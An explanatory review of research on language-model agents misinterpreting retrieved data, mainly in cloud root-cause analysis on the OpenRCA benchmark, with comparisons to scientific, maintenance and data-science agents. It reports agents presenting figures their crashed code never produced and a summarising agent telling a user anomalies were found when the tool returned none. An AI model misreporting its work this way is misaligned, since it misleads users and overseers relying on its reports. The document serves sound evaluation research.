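# Why language-model agents misread the data they retrieve, and whether prompts or system design can prevent it

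## How an agent analyses data, and what counts as misreading it

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. After receiving a task, the model repeatedly calls a tool or writes code, gets the result as text and decides what to do next, until it gives an answer. The model itself is called the base model, and the software around it (prompts, tools, any division into roles and the messages between those roles) is called the framework. Developers have built such agents to handle shop orders, research legal questions and find out why a cloud service went down.

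An agent can retrieve the right data and still misread them. An agent misreads when it has real data and asserts a meaning that the data do not support. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, February 2026) calls this error "hallucination in interpretation" and reports it in 71% of the runs examined, all of which were diagnoses of cloud failures.

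*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of misreading. A shop assistant agent called a tool that returns product details, then told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The tool had worked and its output was complete, but the agent had miscounted the options.

### The loop

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, describe ReAct, a widely used form of the agent loop, as a cycle of thought, action and observation. For data analysis, it helps to divide the cycle into smaller steps. The agent starts with a question, calls a tool or runs some code, and gets a result. It then writes down what it takes the result to mean, chooses the next step based on that interpretation, and eventually stops and states a conclusion.

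In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) write the same cycle in symbols. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a "belief state" $b_t$, its current picture of the situation. It forms a plan $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$ and turns the plan into an action $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. The agent then updates its belief state to $b_{t+1}$, using this observation, its old belief state, its memory, the action it took and any feedback from the environment.

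In this notation, a misreading is an update that adds to $b_{t+1}$ a claim that the observations so far do not support, even though $o_{t+1}$ itself is correct. The next plan depends on $b_{t+1}$, so the agent goes on to collect data based on that claim.

### Root-cause analysis and the OpenRCA benchmark

Much of the evidence on misreading comes from root-cause analysis of large online services, which means finding which component broke first, when, and why. Such a service consists of many programs that call one another. They run in small units called pods, and several pods share a machine, or node. When one component breaks, the trouble spreads to whatever depends on it or sits on the same machine. The analysis uses telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself: metrics (numbers over time, such as processor load), logs (text messages about events) and request traces (the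 path of a request from one component to the next, with the time each call took).

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this work into a benchmark of 335 incidents from three real systems: 51 from a telecom company's database system (Telecom), 136 from a bank (Bank) and 148 from an online marketplace (Market). The telemetry comes to 68.5 GB, or 523 million lines, though Telecom has no logs.

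Each question names a half-hour window and asks for one or more of three elements of the root cause: the component, the start time and the reason. The agent gets a list of possible components and reasons, and its start time counts as correct if it is within a minute of the true one. An answer earns one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise, and anything the question did not ask for is ignored. Kim and colleagues describe a perfect answer as one with all three elements right, which is stricter than the benchmark's rule. Blind guessing would get the reason right about 11% of the time, the component 5% and the start time 3%.

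Xu and colleagues also had three engineers check every incident, and they discarded those where the telemetry did not support the recorded cause. This makes it harder to blame a wrong answer on missing evidence. But the engineers started from the recorded cause and looked for traces of it in the data, which is much easier than working out the cause from the data.

No model can take in 68.5 GB as text, so Xu and colleagues built an agent with two roles. The controller reasons and gives instructions in plain language; its prompt forbids it to write code. The executor turns each instruction into Python, runs it on the telemetry and reports the result. At every step the controller must fill in three fields: an analysis of the last result, a yes or no on whether the problem is solved, and the next instruction. A misreading would first appear in the analysis field of the run record, the full log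 of what the agent did. Kim and colleagues note that the two roles communicate only through natural-language summaries, so the controller never sees the code behind the results it analyses.

A final score is a poor guide to whether the agent read its data correctly. Riddell and colleagues object that OpenRCA mixes reasoning about causes with other skills, such as spotting anomalies and writing code, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of them. A right answer can also hide a misreading. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the agent only had to name the component of a bank's system that had failed. It correctly named the server Tomcat01 but gave the reason as lost network packets, when the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still scored a full point. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern often enough in *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark for legal agents,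 to measure it separately as the "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason" rate.

### One incident, read correctly and misread twice

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, work through a Telecom incident in enough detail to show what a correct reading involves. (In their system ordinary code picks out the anomalies before a language model sees anything.) A single failure occurred between 04:00 and 04:30, and the question asks for the reason. Six components look suspicious:

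- Two database services, db_010 and db_012, show brief spikes in connections between about 04:01 and 04:03.
- Two pods, docker_004 and docker_006, are responding slowly.
- Two nodes, os_018 and os_008, show raised processor load.

There is also a business-level measure of how well the service is working for its users, which engineers call a golden signal. It becomes abnormal at 04:19.

The correct answer is a processor (CPU) fault in the pod docker_006, which has the worst latency of any component in the request traces, at a ratio of 3.9. Its processor load rises above its 99th percentile at 04:19, the same minute the golden signal becomes abnormal, and stays there. The database that docker_006 calls looks healthy, so it did not cause the problem.

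The golden signal rules out the databases as the cause, because their spikes were over by 04:03 and users noticed nothing for another sixteen minutes. An agent might still blame them, since causes come before effects and the spikes are the earliest anomaly in the window. The agent that Xu and colleagues built may be prone to this sort of mistake. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that it tends to settle on the first anomaly it detects. That anomaly need not be the earliest in time, but the agent's instructions send it to the metrics before the request traces, and the evidence pointing to docker_006 was in the traces.

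The raised processor load on os_018 is a side effect of the one bad pod, docker_006. The other easy mistake is to treat that load as the cause, since a machine short of processor time would slow down the pods running on it. But such a shortage would also have affected docker_002, which runs on the same machine and shows nothing unusual.

An agent that made this second mistake would probably have scored full marks, because the question asked only for the reason, and "CPU fault" is correct whether the agent attributes the fault to the pod or to the machine.

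### Errors that look like misreading

Several other errors can produce the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues sort them with yes-or-no questions about the run record. None of their twelve types is specifically for made-up data, so the table's test for that error comes from Barke and colleagues. The examples show how each error could look in the docker_006 incident.

| Error | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
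| Misreading | Did the agent misinterpret what the data means? | It has the normal figures for docker_002 and still says the whole machine was short of processor time |
| Inventing data | Is the claim absent from everything the agent had received? | It quotes a log message, though Telecom has no logs |
| Never fetching the relevant data | Did it skip a relevant measurement or component? | It never looks at the processor load of any pod |
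| Faulty code | Did the code execute correctly? | The script crashes before it returns any figures |
| Wrong time window | Did it analyse the correct period? | It gets the time zone wrong and studies a different half hour |
| Symptom taken for cause | Did it mistake a symptom for the root cause? | It sees the load on os_018, stops there and names os_018 |
| Misattributed evidence | Did the controller misunderstand what the executor's results represent? | The executor plots docker_002 by mistake, and the controller takes the flat line for docker_006 |

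Most of these are easy to tell apart if the run record is complete. Misreading differs from inventing in that the agent had something to read. Barke and colleagues count a misinterpretation only if the agent received relevant output and drew an inference that contradicts it, leaves out a crucial part of it or gets the arithmetic or logic wrong. Three people independently labelled 30 failed runs using the group's nine categories, and agreed closely (a mean kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That figure covers all nine categories, so it doesn't measure how well people agree on the boundary between inventing and misreading. Other groups make similar distinctions. Zhou and colleagues separate "Observation Misuse" from faulty tool calls and fabricated facts, and *TRAIL* (2025), a catalogue of agent errors, lists misinterpreted tool output alongside poor retrieval.

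Mistaking a symptom for the cause is the hard case to classify. Both of its rows in the docker_006 incident end with the agent blaming os_018, and they differ only in what the agent had already fetched. If it had the figures for docker_002, its claim contradicts those figures, which is a misreading by any definition. If it had only the load on os_018, its claim goes beyond the data without contradicting them, and a careful labeller could choose either category. Kim and colleagues allow both, since they record every error they see in a run. Barke and colleagues allow only one label, for the step from which the run never recovers. Rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

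*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* divides failures more coarsely, into two types. Its method works backwards from the correct answer to check whether the extracted evidence could have led there. The failure is a "Reasoning Gap" if it could have and "Data Ambiguity" if it could not. Reasoning Gaps include misreadings, but also many other failures.

### Unfaithful to the data, or false about the world

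Researchers usually divide hallucinations into two kinds. Lin and colleagues call them faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input the model was given, and factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world. The first sense of the word is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. People only later used it for false statements in general.

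An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text the model read. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, the correct year.

Misreading is a failure to be faithful to the retrieved data. If an agent blames docker_006 on a hunch, against its own reading of the figures, its answer is unfaithful to the data even though docker_006 is the actual cause. An agent that correctly reports the output of a broken sensor has not misread the data, although what it reports is false.

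*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of faithfulness to agents, which can be unfaithful to their instructions, to the history of their actions, or to what they observe. Misreading data falls in the last group, but so does clicking a button that isn't there, which is closer to invention. The paper excludes mistakes that come from ignorance of the subject. That exclusion is awkward for data analysis because the run record may not show whether ignorance caused the mistake. For example, an agent might blame os_018 because it ignored the figures for docker_002, or because it didn't know that pods on one machine compete for the same processor.

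Liu and colleagues would draw a narrower boundary in another respect, because they call a claim a hallucination only if it is false according to a stated reference, such as a document or a database. They class a claim that the reference can't settle as unknown. Misreading as defined above is broader because it includes claims that the data merely fail to support. Liu and colleagues agree with Kim and colleagues on the main point, that a model can retrieve exactly the right facts and still misinterpret them.

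## The study that named the failure: 1,675 runs on cloud incidents

Kim and colleagues took the controller-and-executor agent that Xu and colleagues had built for OpenRCA and ran it on all 335 incidents with each of five base models, keeping the framework the same, for a total of 1,675 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) from the big providers; Solar Pro 2, a compact model; and GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights anyone can download. On average, a run took 11.1 steps and about 22 minutes, and cost about 83 cents.

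Only 125 of the 1,675 runs (7.5%) gave a fully correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 12.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 the lowest, 3.9%. Newer models do better in the same framework. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that the agent with GPT-5.2 solved 29.4% of cases in Telecom, 27.9% in Bank and 14.2% in Market.

Low scores on OpenRCA were already known by February 2026. Xu and colleagues had reached only 11.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues wanted to find out where the runs went wrong. A developer who knows only the score can't tell whether to pay for a better model, rewrite the prompt or redesign the framework.

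### Labelling the runs

Reading 1,675 run records by hand was not feasible, so Kim and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.5, to analyse them in two stages. In the first stage, it recorded whatever seemed to have gone wrong, following a fixed output format but no list of errors. The researchers then merged these findings into categories and turned each category into a yes-or-no question, which they hoped would limit bias and make the results easier to reproduce. In the second stage, Claude Code answered the questions. The question for misreading was "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?"

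It is harder to tell how much of this people checked. Kim and colleagues write that they "verified every classification before inclusion in the final taxonomy". This could mean that someone checked every label on every run, or only that someone checked each category before adding it to the list, which is a far smaller job. Seven of the questions apply to whole runs, so checking every answer to those would have taken about 11,700 judgements, and the study automated the work because there was too much to read. But Kim and colleagues also name human verification as a limit on how far their method can scale, which suggests that they did a fair amount of it.

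### Twelve types of failure

The final list has twelve types in three groups. Seven are errors in the reasoning or code of a single role, either the controller or the executor. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of the seven occurred, with the fully correct rate at the top for comparison.

| | All runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | Solar Pro 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
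|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Misreading | 71.2 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Incomplete exploration | 63.9 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| Symptom taken for cause | 39.9 | 40.0 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| Faulty code | 27.2 | 1.8 | 41.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 65.5 |
| Only one kind of telemetry used | 26.9 | 35.5 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 39.3 |
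| Wrong time window | 23.3 | 14.3 | 24.8 | 14.0 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| No cross-checking | 18.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 35.4 |

In the runs with incomplete exploration, agents often ignored whole categories of metrics listed in the prompt. For example, they checked processor load but never looked at the network. Many also used only metrics and never opened the logs or request traces. The wrong time windows were mostly due to time zone errors.

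The rate of faulty code varied far more between the five models than the rate of misreading. Claude Sonnet 4 had faulty code in 65.5% of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 1.8%. The same two models also had the highest and lowest rates of misreading, but those were much closer together, at 79.5% and 66.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had the lowest score of any model that Xu and colleagues tried in this framework, which they attributed to its failure to recover from code errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have largely overcome that problem and has the best score of the five, but it still misread something in about two-thirds of its runs.

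The second group covers the exchange between controller and executor. Sometimes the executor's code did not follow the controller's instructions (18.8%). In other cases, the controller repeated an instruction that had already failed (8.3%) or misinterpreted what the executor's results represented (3.4%).

These three percentages are shares of steps, although Kim and colleagues print them in the same table as the shares of runs. The counts behind them imply a total of about 2,150 steps, but the full set of runs must have had around 18,600. The smaller total would fit the 41 Bank incidents used elsewhere in the paper, with five models taking ten or eleven steps each, but the paper doesn't explain it. Whatever its source, a share of steps can't be compared directly with a share of runs, so the table doesn't show that misreading is twenty times as common as misattributed evidence. An error that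 occurs at random in 3.4% of steps would appear in about a third of eleven-step runs.

The last two types are failures of the agent's environment. The Python session keeps its data in memory between steps, and agents that reloaded the same files sometimes ran out of memory, which happened in 2 of 41 Bank scenarios. Agents also ran out of steps in 4.1% of runs overall and 10.4% of those with GPT-5 mini.

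### What 71.2% counts

A run counts towards the 71.2% if the agent misread its data at least once, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the agent misreads a given result. If every step carried the same independent risk of a misreading, a risk of about 11% would be enough to produce at least one in 71% of eleven-step runs. The figure is therefore compatible with an agent that reads its data correctly about nine times out of ten. It is also compatible with a much worse agent, since a run with many misreadings still counts only once. The counts establish only a minimum rate of 6% of steps, because 1,193 runs had at least one misreading each and there were some 18,600 steps in total.

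Models with similar misreading rates per run can also have different rates per step. GPT-5 mini accounts for roughly 660 of the about 2,150 steps in the sample, and Solar Pro 2 for roughly 230. If both models worked on the same incidents, GPT-5 mini took nearly three times as many steps and so had many more chances to misread something, yet its rate per run was slightly lower (69.3% against 72.8%). Solar Pro 2 is therefore probably less reliable at reading data by a wider margin than the per-run rates suggest.

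The 71% figure also doesn't show how many failures misreading caused, because a run can carry several labels and the data don't identify which error made the diagnosis fail. The seven types in the table add up to an average of 2.7 labels per run. An agent might misread a spike in database connections at the third step, drop the idea at the fifth, and then fail because it never looked at the network. Misreading can't explain all the failures, since at least 357 (23%) of the 1,550 runs without a fully correct answer have no misreading label.

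Some of the 1,193 misread runs may have ended in the right answer. Kim and colleagues don't break the labels down by outcome, but later work on similar tasks suggests that this is common. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data pipelines, the successor to OpenRCA found that a large share of correct identifications were ungrounded. *DataTrace* also cites a study of software agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, took a chaotic or unverified route.

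### How reliable the label is

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud failures, examined failed runs from 11 models. In some, the agent retrieved useful evidence but misinterpreted it or gave it too little weight. The paper presents these runs as examples and does not report how often the error occurs.

Kim and colleagues describe misreading only in general terms, as a controller imposing a coherent story on the data. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* gives a good example from a different agent on the same benchmark. The true cause was network latency in a service called cartservice. The agent had figures showing that the service's response time jumped by 1,977% at exactly the right minute, and it listed cartservice as a candidate. It then dismissed the service as "mostly symptom" and blamed a machine whose anomalies were larger and had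 started earlier.

The same work audited 70 Market cases with its method of working backwards from the correct answer. The auditing model found that the evidence was there for 120 of the 130 wrong elements (a component, a reason or a time), so missing evidence does not look like the main problem. However, the agent never brought up some of these signals, and a model that already knows the answer will find a path to it more easily.

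The number of runs that deserve the label is much less certain, partly because the question is broad. Almost any wrong conclusion drawn from data misinterprets the data in some sense. Kim and colleagues call their categories mutually exclusive but give no rule for separating misreading from mistaking a symptom for a cause. Invented data has no category of its own and is probably counted as misreading too, since their shorthand for misreading is "narrative fabrication".

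Riddell and colleagues, who also studied root-cause analysis, sorted the same kinds of mistakes into 16 types of failure. Their "metric interpretation error" covers only mistakes about what a metric measures, such as reading a rise as a fall or confusing a running total with a current level. They have separate labels for invented evidence, events put in the wrong order and unsupported causal links. A labeller could reasonably answer yes to Kim and colleagues' question for any of these errors.

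The question is so broad that two people might answer it differently, but Kim and colleagues report no measure of agreement between raters. Riddell and colleagues had two of their team independently review 30 run records that their judge model, GPT-5, had already labelled. They report a kappa of 0.92 but don't make clear whether it measures the two reviewers' agreement with each other or with GPT-5.

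Agreement may be lower when the judgement is about what telemetry means. For the audit of Market cases, two site reliability engineers (the people who keep such services running) were given the correct answers and judged whether the evidence identified them for 30 wrong elements. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports a kappa of 0.625 for their agreement. Four of the six elements they disagreed on involved the same fault, a terminated process, where one engineer recognised a restart in the figures and the other did not.

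Hindsight may also have biased the labels. Kim and colleagues don't say whether Opus 4.5 was given the recorded cause when it labelled a run, but it could hardly have answered "Did the agent mistake a symptom for the root cause?" without it. A labeller told that docker_006 was at fault will treat a remark about the load on os_018 as a misinterpretation, though the same remark would have passed for good analysis if os_018 had been at fault.

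In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured how far a hint can sway an AI judge. The judges had the full run record and tools to check the outcome. The researchers added one false sentence to the prompt, stating that an expert had already reviewed the run and found that it had failed or succeeded. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without the hint. On four of the five datasets, the hint more easily led judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

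Another test by Brown and colleagues more closely resembles the labelling of OpenRCA runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of seven or nine error types as present or absent in a failed run, and one of the lists included misinterpreted results. When a note specifically asserted that an error was present, the model marked more types as present than it had without the note. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than filler text. Knowing the correct answer to an incident falls somewhere between these two kinds of note, so these results make it plausible that hindsight affected the OpenRCA labels but don't show that it did.

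One way to test whether misreading leads to wrong diagnoses would be to compare the runs that succeeded with those that failed. Without that breakdown, we have only the totals for the five models, which show misreading rising almost in step as the fully correct rate falls. This pattern is equally consistent with misreading causing wrong diagnoses and with runs being more likely to be labeled as misreading when their diagnoses are wrong.

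The same doubt applies to the similarity of the five rates. Every model failed on at least 87% of the incidents, so a labeller inclined to say yes whenever a run had failed would find high and similar rates for all of them. The question about faulty code doesn't have this problem, because a crash is visible in the record.

Riddell and colleagues compared their labels with the outcomes and found mixed results. Runs in which the agent fixed on one hypothesis too early, stalled, picked its evidence arbitrarily or failed to update its beliefs were at least 45% less likely to contain the right answer. But runs in which it blamed a component that only showed the symptom, or relied on weak evidence, were more likely to contain the right answer. The researchers attribute this to their requirement of three hypotheses per incident, because a model that was confident in its first hypothesis would add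 poor ones to complete the list. A label can evidently identify bad reasoning correctly without explaining why a diagnosis failed.

Opus 4.5 might also have been biased towards Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same company. Riddell and colleagues chose a judge from outside the tested models because language models may prefer their own output. Any such bias did not stop Opus 4.5 from giving Claude Sonnet 4 the most misreading labels of the five models.

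The benchmark may also make some correct readings look like misreadings. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that in one half of the Market data, 26 of 70 cases share their half-hour window with a second fault. The typical gap between faults is 26.6 minutes, shorter than the window, so traces of a neighbouring fault often remain in the data. An agent that correctly reads these traces as signs of a fault will still get the answer wrong, and a labeller working from the recorded cause could easily conclude that the agent misread the data. Nobody has counted how often this happened in the 1,675 runs.

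### "Architecture" or "framework"

Kim and colleagues published the study twice, with the same numbers but a slightly different conclusion. In the February 2026 preprint, they attribute the most common failures to the shared "agent architecture". In the version for a workshop on cloud intelligence, they instead blame the "agent framework", which they define as the controller and executor layer, distinct from the underlying language model.

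The new wording makes the claim more definite. Readers could take an agent's architecture to include the model, whereas a fault in the framework should shrink when the framework changes and the model stays the same. The diagnostic runs can't test this, because all 1,675 used the same framework. Both versions also call misreading consistent with the "generative bias" of language models, which would make the model at least partly the cause.

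## How often agents misread data in other kinds of work

The 71% figure comes from one framework on one benchmark, so it could reflect a quirk of either. Researchers have found similar errors in scientific analysis, industrial maintenance and general data science, but nobody else has counted exactly what Kim and colleagues counted, and most of the other studies use broader categories that mix misreading with other errors. In a benchmark of database questions, the main problem is planning and coding the calculation rather than misreading the data.

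### Scientific findings

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, makes it possible to compare analysing data with interpreting them. A user gives it a dataset and a research objective. It then runs many agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. Finally, it writes reports that cite a paper or the underlying code for every statement.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 102 statements from three reports by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation combining the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers it cited. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

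| Origin of the statement | Upheld | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is still probably real, because a gap this large would turn up only about one time in fifty if the two were equally reliable. But that calculation assumes the statements are independent, and they came from just three reports, so one bad line of reasoning could have made several of them wrong.

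The labels "supported" and "refuted" also mean different things for different types of statements. An expert can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but has no equally standard way to check an interpretation. The expert may have rejected some of the eight interpretations because they preferred another reading. In other cases, the agent may have read the data correctly, and the problem may have been the literature it relied on.

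In one run, Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its interpretation went further than the data. For the 15 most important substances, its figures almost exactly matched those of the researchers who had collected the data (R² = 0.998). Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out that they were making new ones. However, the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, and ruling out a pathway requires knowing how fast it is running. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive.

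*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology by rebuilding the analyses and comparing the results with those from randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis was that a cell line's baseline activity in five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly it responds to radiation through p53, a gene that reacts to DNA damage. The correlation was weakly negative, and 76% of random five-gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong.

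That dataset had complete data for only four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation (one positive, one negative), so a perfect correlation would occur by chance 8% of the time. A rank test on these data therefore could not have supported the claim at the usual 5% significance level.

Kosmos did better on the second hypothesis, which named two genes. One of them, CDO1, predicted the radiation response better than all but 0.4% of random genes, while the other did no better than chance. The third hypothesis, a 12-gene signature for predicting the return of prostate cancer, had some predictive value, but many random signatures had effects just as large. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate a rate. Overstating a hypothesis is also less serious than overstating a finding, although Nusrat and Nusrat write that Kosmos presented the p53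 link as an interesting discovery.

### Diagnosis without the controller and executor

Agents also draw unsupported conclusions about failures when they work in much simpler frameworks than the one Kim and colleagues tested. Riddell and colleagues gave their agents a list of alerts that ordinary software had already produced from the telemetry, a map of the system, and a few simple tools for exploring it, so the agents wrote no code and did not have to find anomalies themselves.

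The researchers ran six open-weight models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, through 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults in two systems, OpenRCA's Market and a separate test system called MicroSS. Even with three guesses per incident, the best result for naming both the faulty component and the type of fault was 36% on MicroSS and 9% on Market.

GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the run records for 16 types of reasoning failure. It found an average of 5.1 types per record for ReAct agents and 4.6 for models that received everything at once and answered in a single pass, so the ReAct loop can't be the only source of these errors. The most common group was claims with too little support: invented evidence, weak evidence, events in the wrong order and causal links that the data didn't support. Arithmetic mistakes were rare for every model.

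These numbers probably overstate the problem for current agents. The models were small by today's standards, and requiring three hypotheses probably added some weak ones.

Models sometimes did better with less data. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts from request traces, accuracy usually rose, by up to about 7 percentage points for complete diagnoses. They noticed that models often focused on the calls between services and ignored other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

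### Industrial maintenance

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied agents that maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Several specialised agents fetch sensor data, identify likely faults, run forecasts and draw up work orders, and another summarises the outcome for the user. Human reviewers read 225 run records from six models and found hallucinations in 68.3% of the records. The rate ranged from 52.4% to 81.0% across models.

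This is close to the 71% for cloud failures, but mostly by coincidence. Badave and colleagues define hallucination broadly enough to include skipping a required step, which was the most common type (95 runs), and answering outside an agent's assigned role. Only two of their five types resemble misreading: claims that contradicted the data (65 runs) and conclusions that did not follow from their premises (21 runs). Together, these two types cover at most 38% of the runs, and some of the 65 involved invented data.

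The agents hallucinated in 43.0% of the runs in which they retrieved their data accurately, compared with 89.6% of the others. Accurate retrieval therefore helped a great deal but didn't solve the problem, though the 43.0% includes every type of hallucination.

In one run, the user asked whether a chiller's cooling water flow had shown any anomalies during a particular week. The agents downloaded the right data, confirmed that the file included the right sensor and ran a detection tool, which returned no result. The summarising agent then told the user that anomalies had been detected. This is closer to inventing data than to misreading it, since there was no result to interpret. But an agent could also make this mistake by treating the fact that the tool had run as evidence that it had found something.

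The study also gives a reason to be careful with automated counts of misreading. When a language model classified the same 225 records, its labels matched the reviewers' reasonably well for skipped steps and false claims (kappa around 0.6). But it caught only 4 of the 21 conclusions that the reviewers had flagged as not following from their premises, and it flagged 6 that they had not (kappa 0.21). One possible reason is that its prompt had places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but not for the tool outputs, without which it would be hard to tell whether a conclusion followed from the data.

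### Written reports

Most real data analysis ends in a report, which leaves more room for misinterpretation than a single number does. *DSAEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 641 data science problems, from statistical tests to image recognition, that each end in a report. The researchers ran 13 models on the problems and had two AI judges score each run's reasoning, code and final result out of ten. Among the 8,308 runs that scored below perfect, the judges cited poor interpretation of results or charts in 41.8%. Only failure to do everything the task required was more common, at 52.1%.

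A perfect score was extremely rare, so 41.8% is close to the category's share of all runs. But the category is loose, because a badly designed chart counts the same as a false conclusion, and a run that scored nine the same as one that scored two.

When the researchers inspected failed runs by hand, they also found reports that cited results the agent had never produced. The code had crashed or stopped early, but the reports gave specific accuracy figures or model settings as though it had finished. The researchers don't say how often this happened. It counts as invention under the definitions used here, but someone who reads only the agent's report can't tell an invented figure from a misread one.

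The judges could get this wrong too. In one published evaluation, a judge said a forecasting report gave error figures the code had not produced, then wrote that the code had calculated them. Its real objection seems to have been that the agent reported an average error of 77.28% when the reference answer was 2.62%.

### Questions that have a computable answer

The Data Agent Benchmark provides the strongest evidence against treating misreading as the main problem. For the benchmark, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*) wrote 104 questions of the kind companies ask about their own data, such as how many defence contracts were worth more than a million dollars. The questions are hard because the agent has to combine several databases, in which the same item may have different identifiers, and often has to extract values from ordinary prose. The best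 of three agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex framework, answered 57% correctly on a single attempt.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify a sample of 196 failed runs. Among those that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had the right plan and data but a faulty implementation, 31% had a plan that could not have worked, and only 11% used the wrong data. In one faulty implementation, the agent's code searched for "male" and also matched "female", so it recorded some patients' gender incorrectly. One of the bad plans averaged each book's average rating when the question called for the average of all the individual ratings. In both cases, the agent could have read its output correctly and still given a wrong answer, because the output itself was wrong.

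The exact split between planning and implementation errors is uncertain. When GPT-5.4 relabelled the same runs, it attributed 42% to planning and 44% to implementation, and a human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 runs. The finding that agents usually choose the right data is more reliable, since both models attributed 13% or less to choosing the wrong data.

The classification had no category for misread results, which makes it harder to conclude that these agents rarely misread them. Ma and colleagues based their five categories on 30 failed runs from a single dataset of book reviews. GPT-5 could only decide which of the five applied, so a misreading would have been counted in another category or missed.

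At least one of their examples looks like a misreading. An agent had found the correct answer to a question about sales data, but its instructions warned that some identifiers in the dataset were corrupted. The warning applied to other questions. The agent assumed its answer must be wrong because it had not cleaned the identifiers, and gave an incorrect one instead. Without the warning, it answered correctly in two of five attempts.

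Ma and colleagues also excluded the questions that call for the most interpretation, open-ended ones such as "why are my sales going down?", because they have no single, stable answer to score against. The benchmark results are good evidence that calculation is the main difficulty when a question has a computable answer, but they don't measure how well the same agents would explain a fall in sales.

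### Right answers on wrong grounds

An agent can reach the right answer without the evidence to justify it. *Cloud-OpsBench* measures how often this happens, using 754 faults that its builders introduced into two test systems, an online shop and a train-booking service. They recorded how each system responded to a large set of diagnostic queries, so every agent investigates the same recording. For each fault, annotators listed the facts needed to establish the cause and the tool outputs that would reveal them. An agent's evidence counts as complete if the outputs it retrieved establish enough of those facts, regardless of how the agent explains its reasoning.

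GPT-5 named the right component and fault but had incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases for the shop and 29.4% for the booking service. No model got more than 78% of the shop cases or 68% of the booking cases right, so at least two-fifths of GPT-5's correct answers on each system lacked complete evidence. In some runs, agents submitted the right diagnosis without tracing the failure to the affected component.

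The measure covers only what an agent retrieved, so it isn't a rate of misreading. An agent that fetched everything and misunderstood all of it would still have complete evidence. The standard may also be stricter than necessary, since a good engineer might stop before making every check. But the agents chose their answers from lists of possible components and faults, which makes it easier to be right with little evidence.

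Scoring only the final answers can't reveal any of this. *Cloud-OpsBench* tested one model, GLM-5.1, in several frameworks and found that its accuracy stayed about the same while the share of cases with complete evidence varied substantially.

As the Tomcat01 diagnosis showed, a scorer that checks only which component the agent named does not assess the agent's reasoning. Similarly, the scripts that score the Data Agent Benchmark accept any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if the agent has added false statements.

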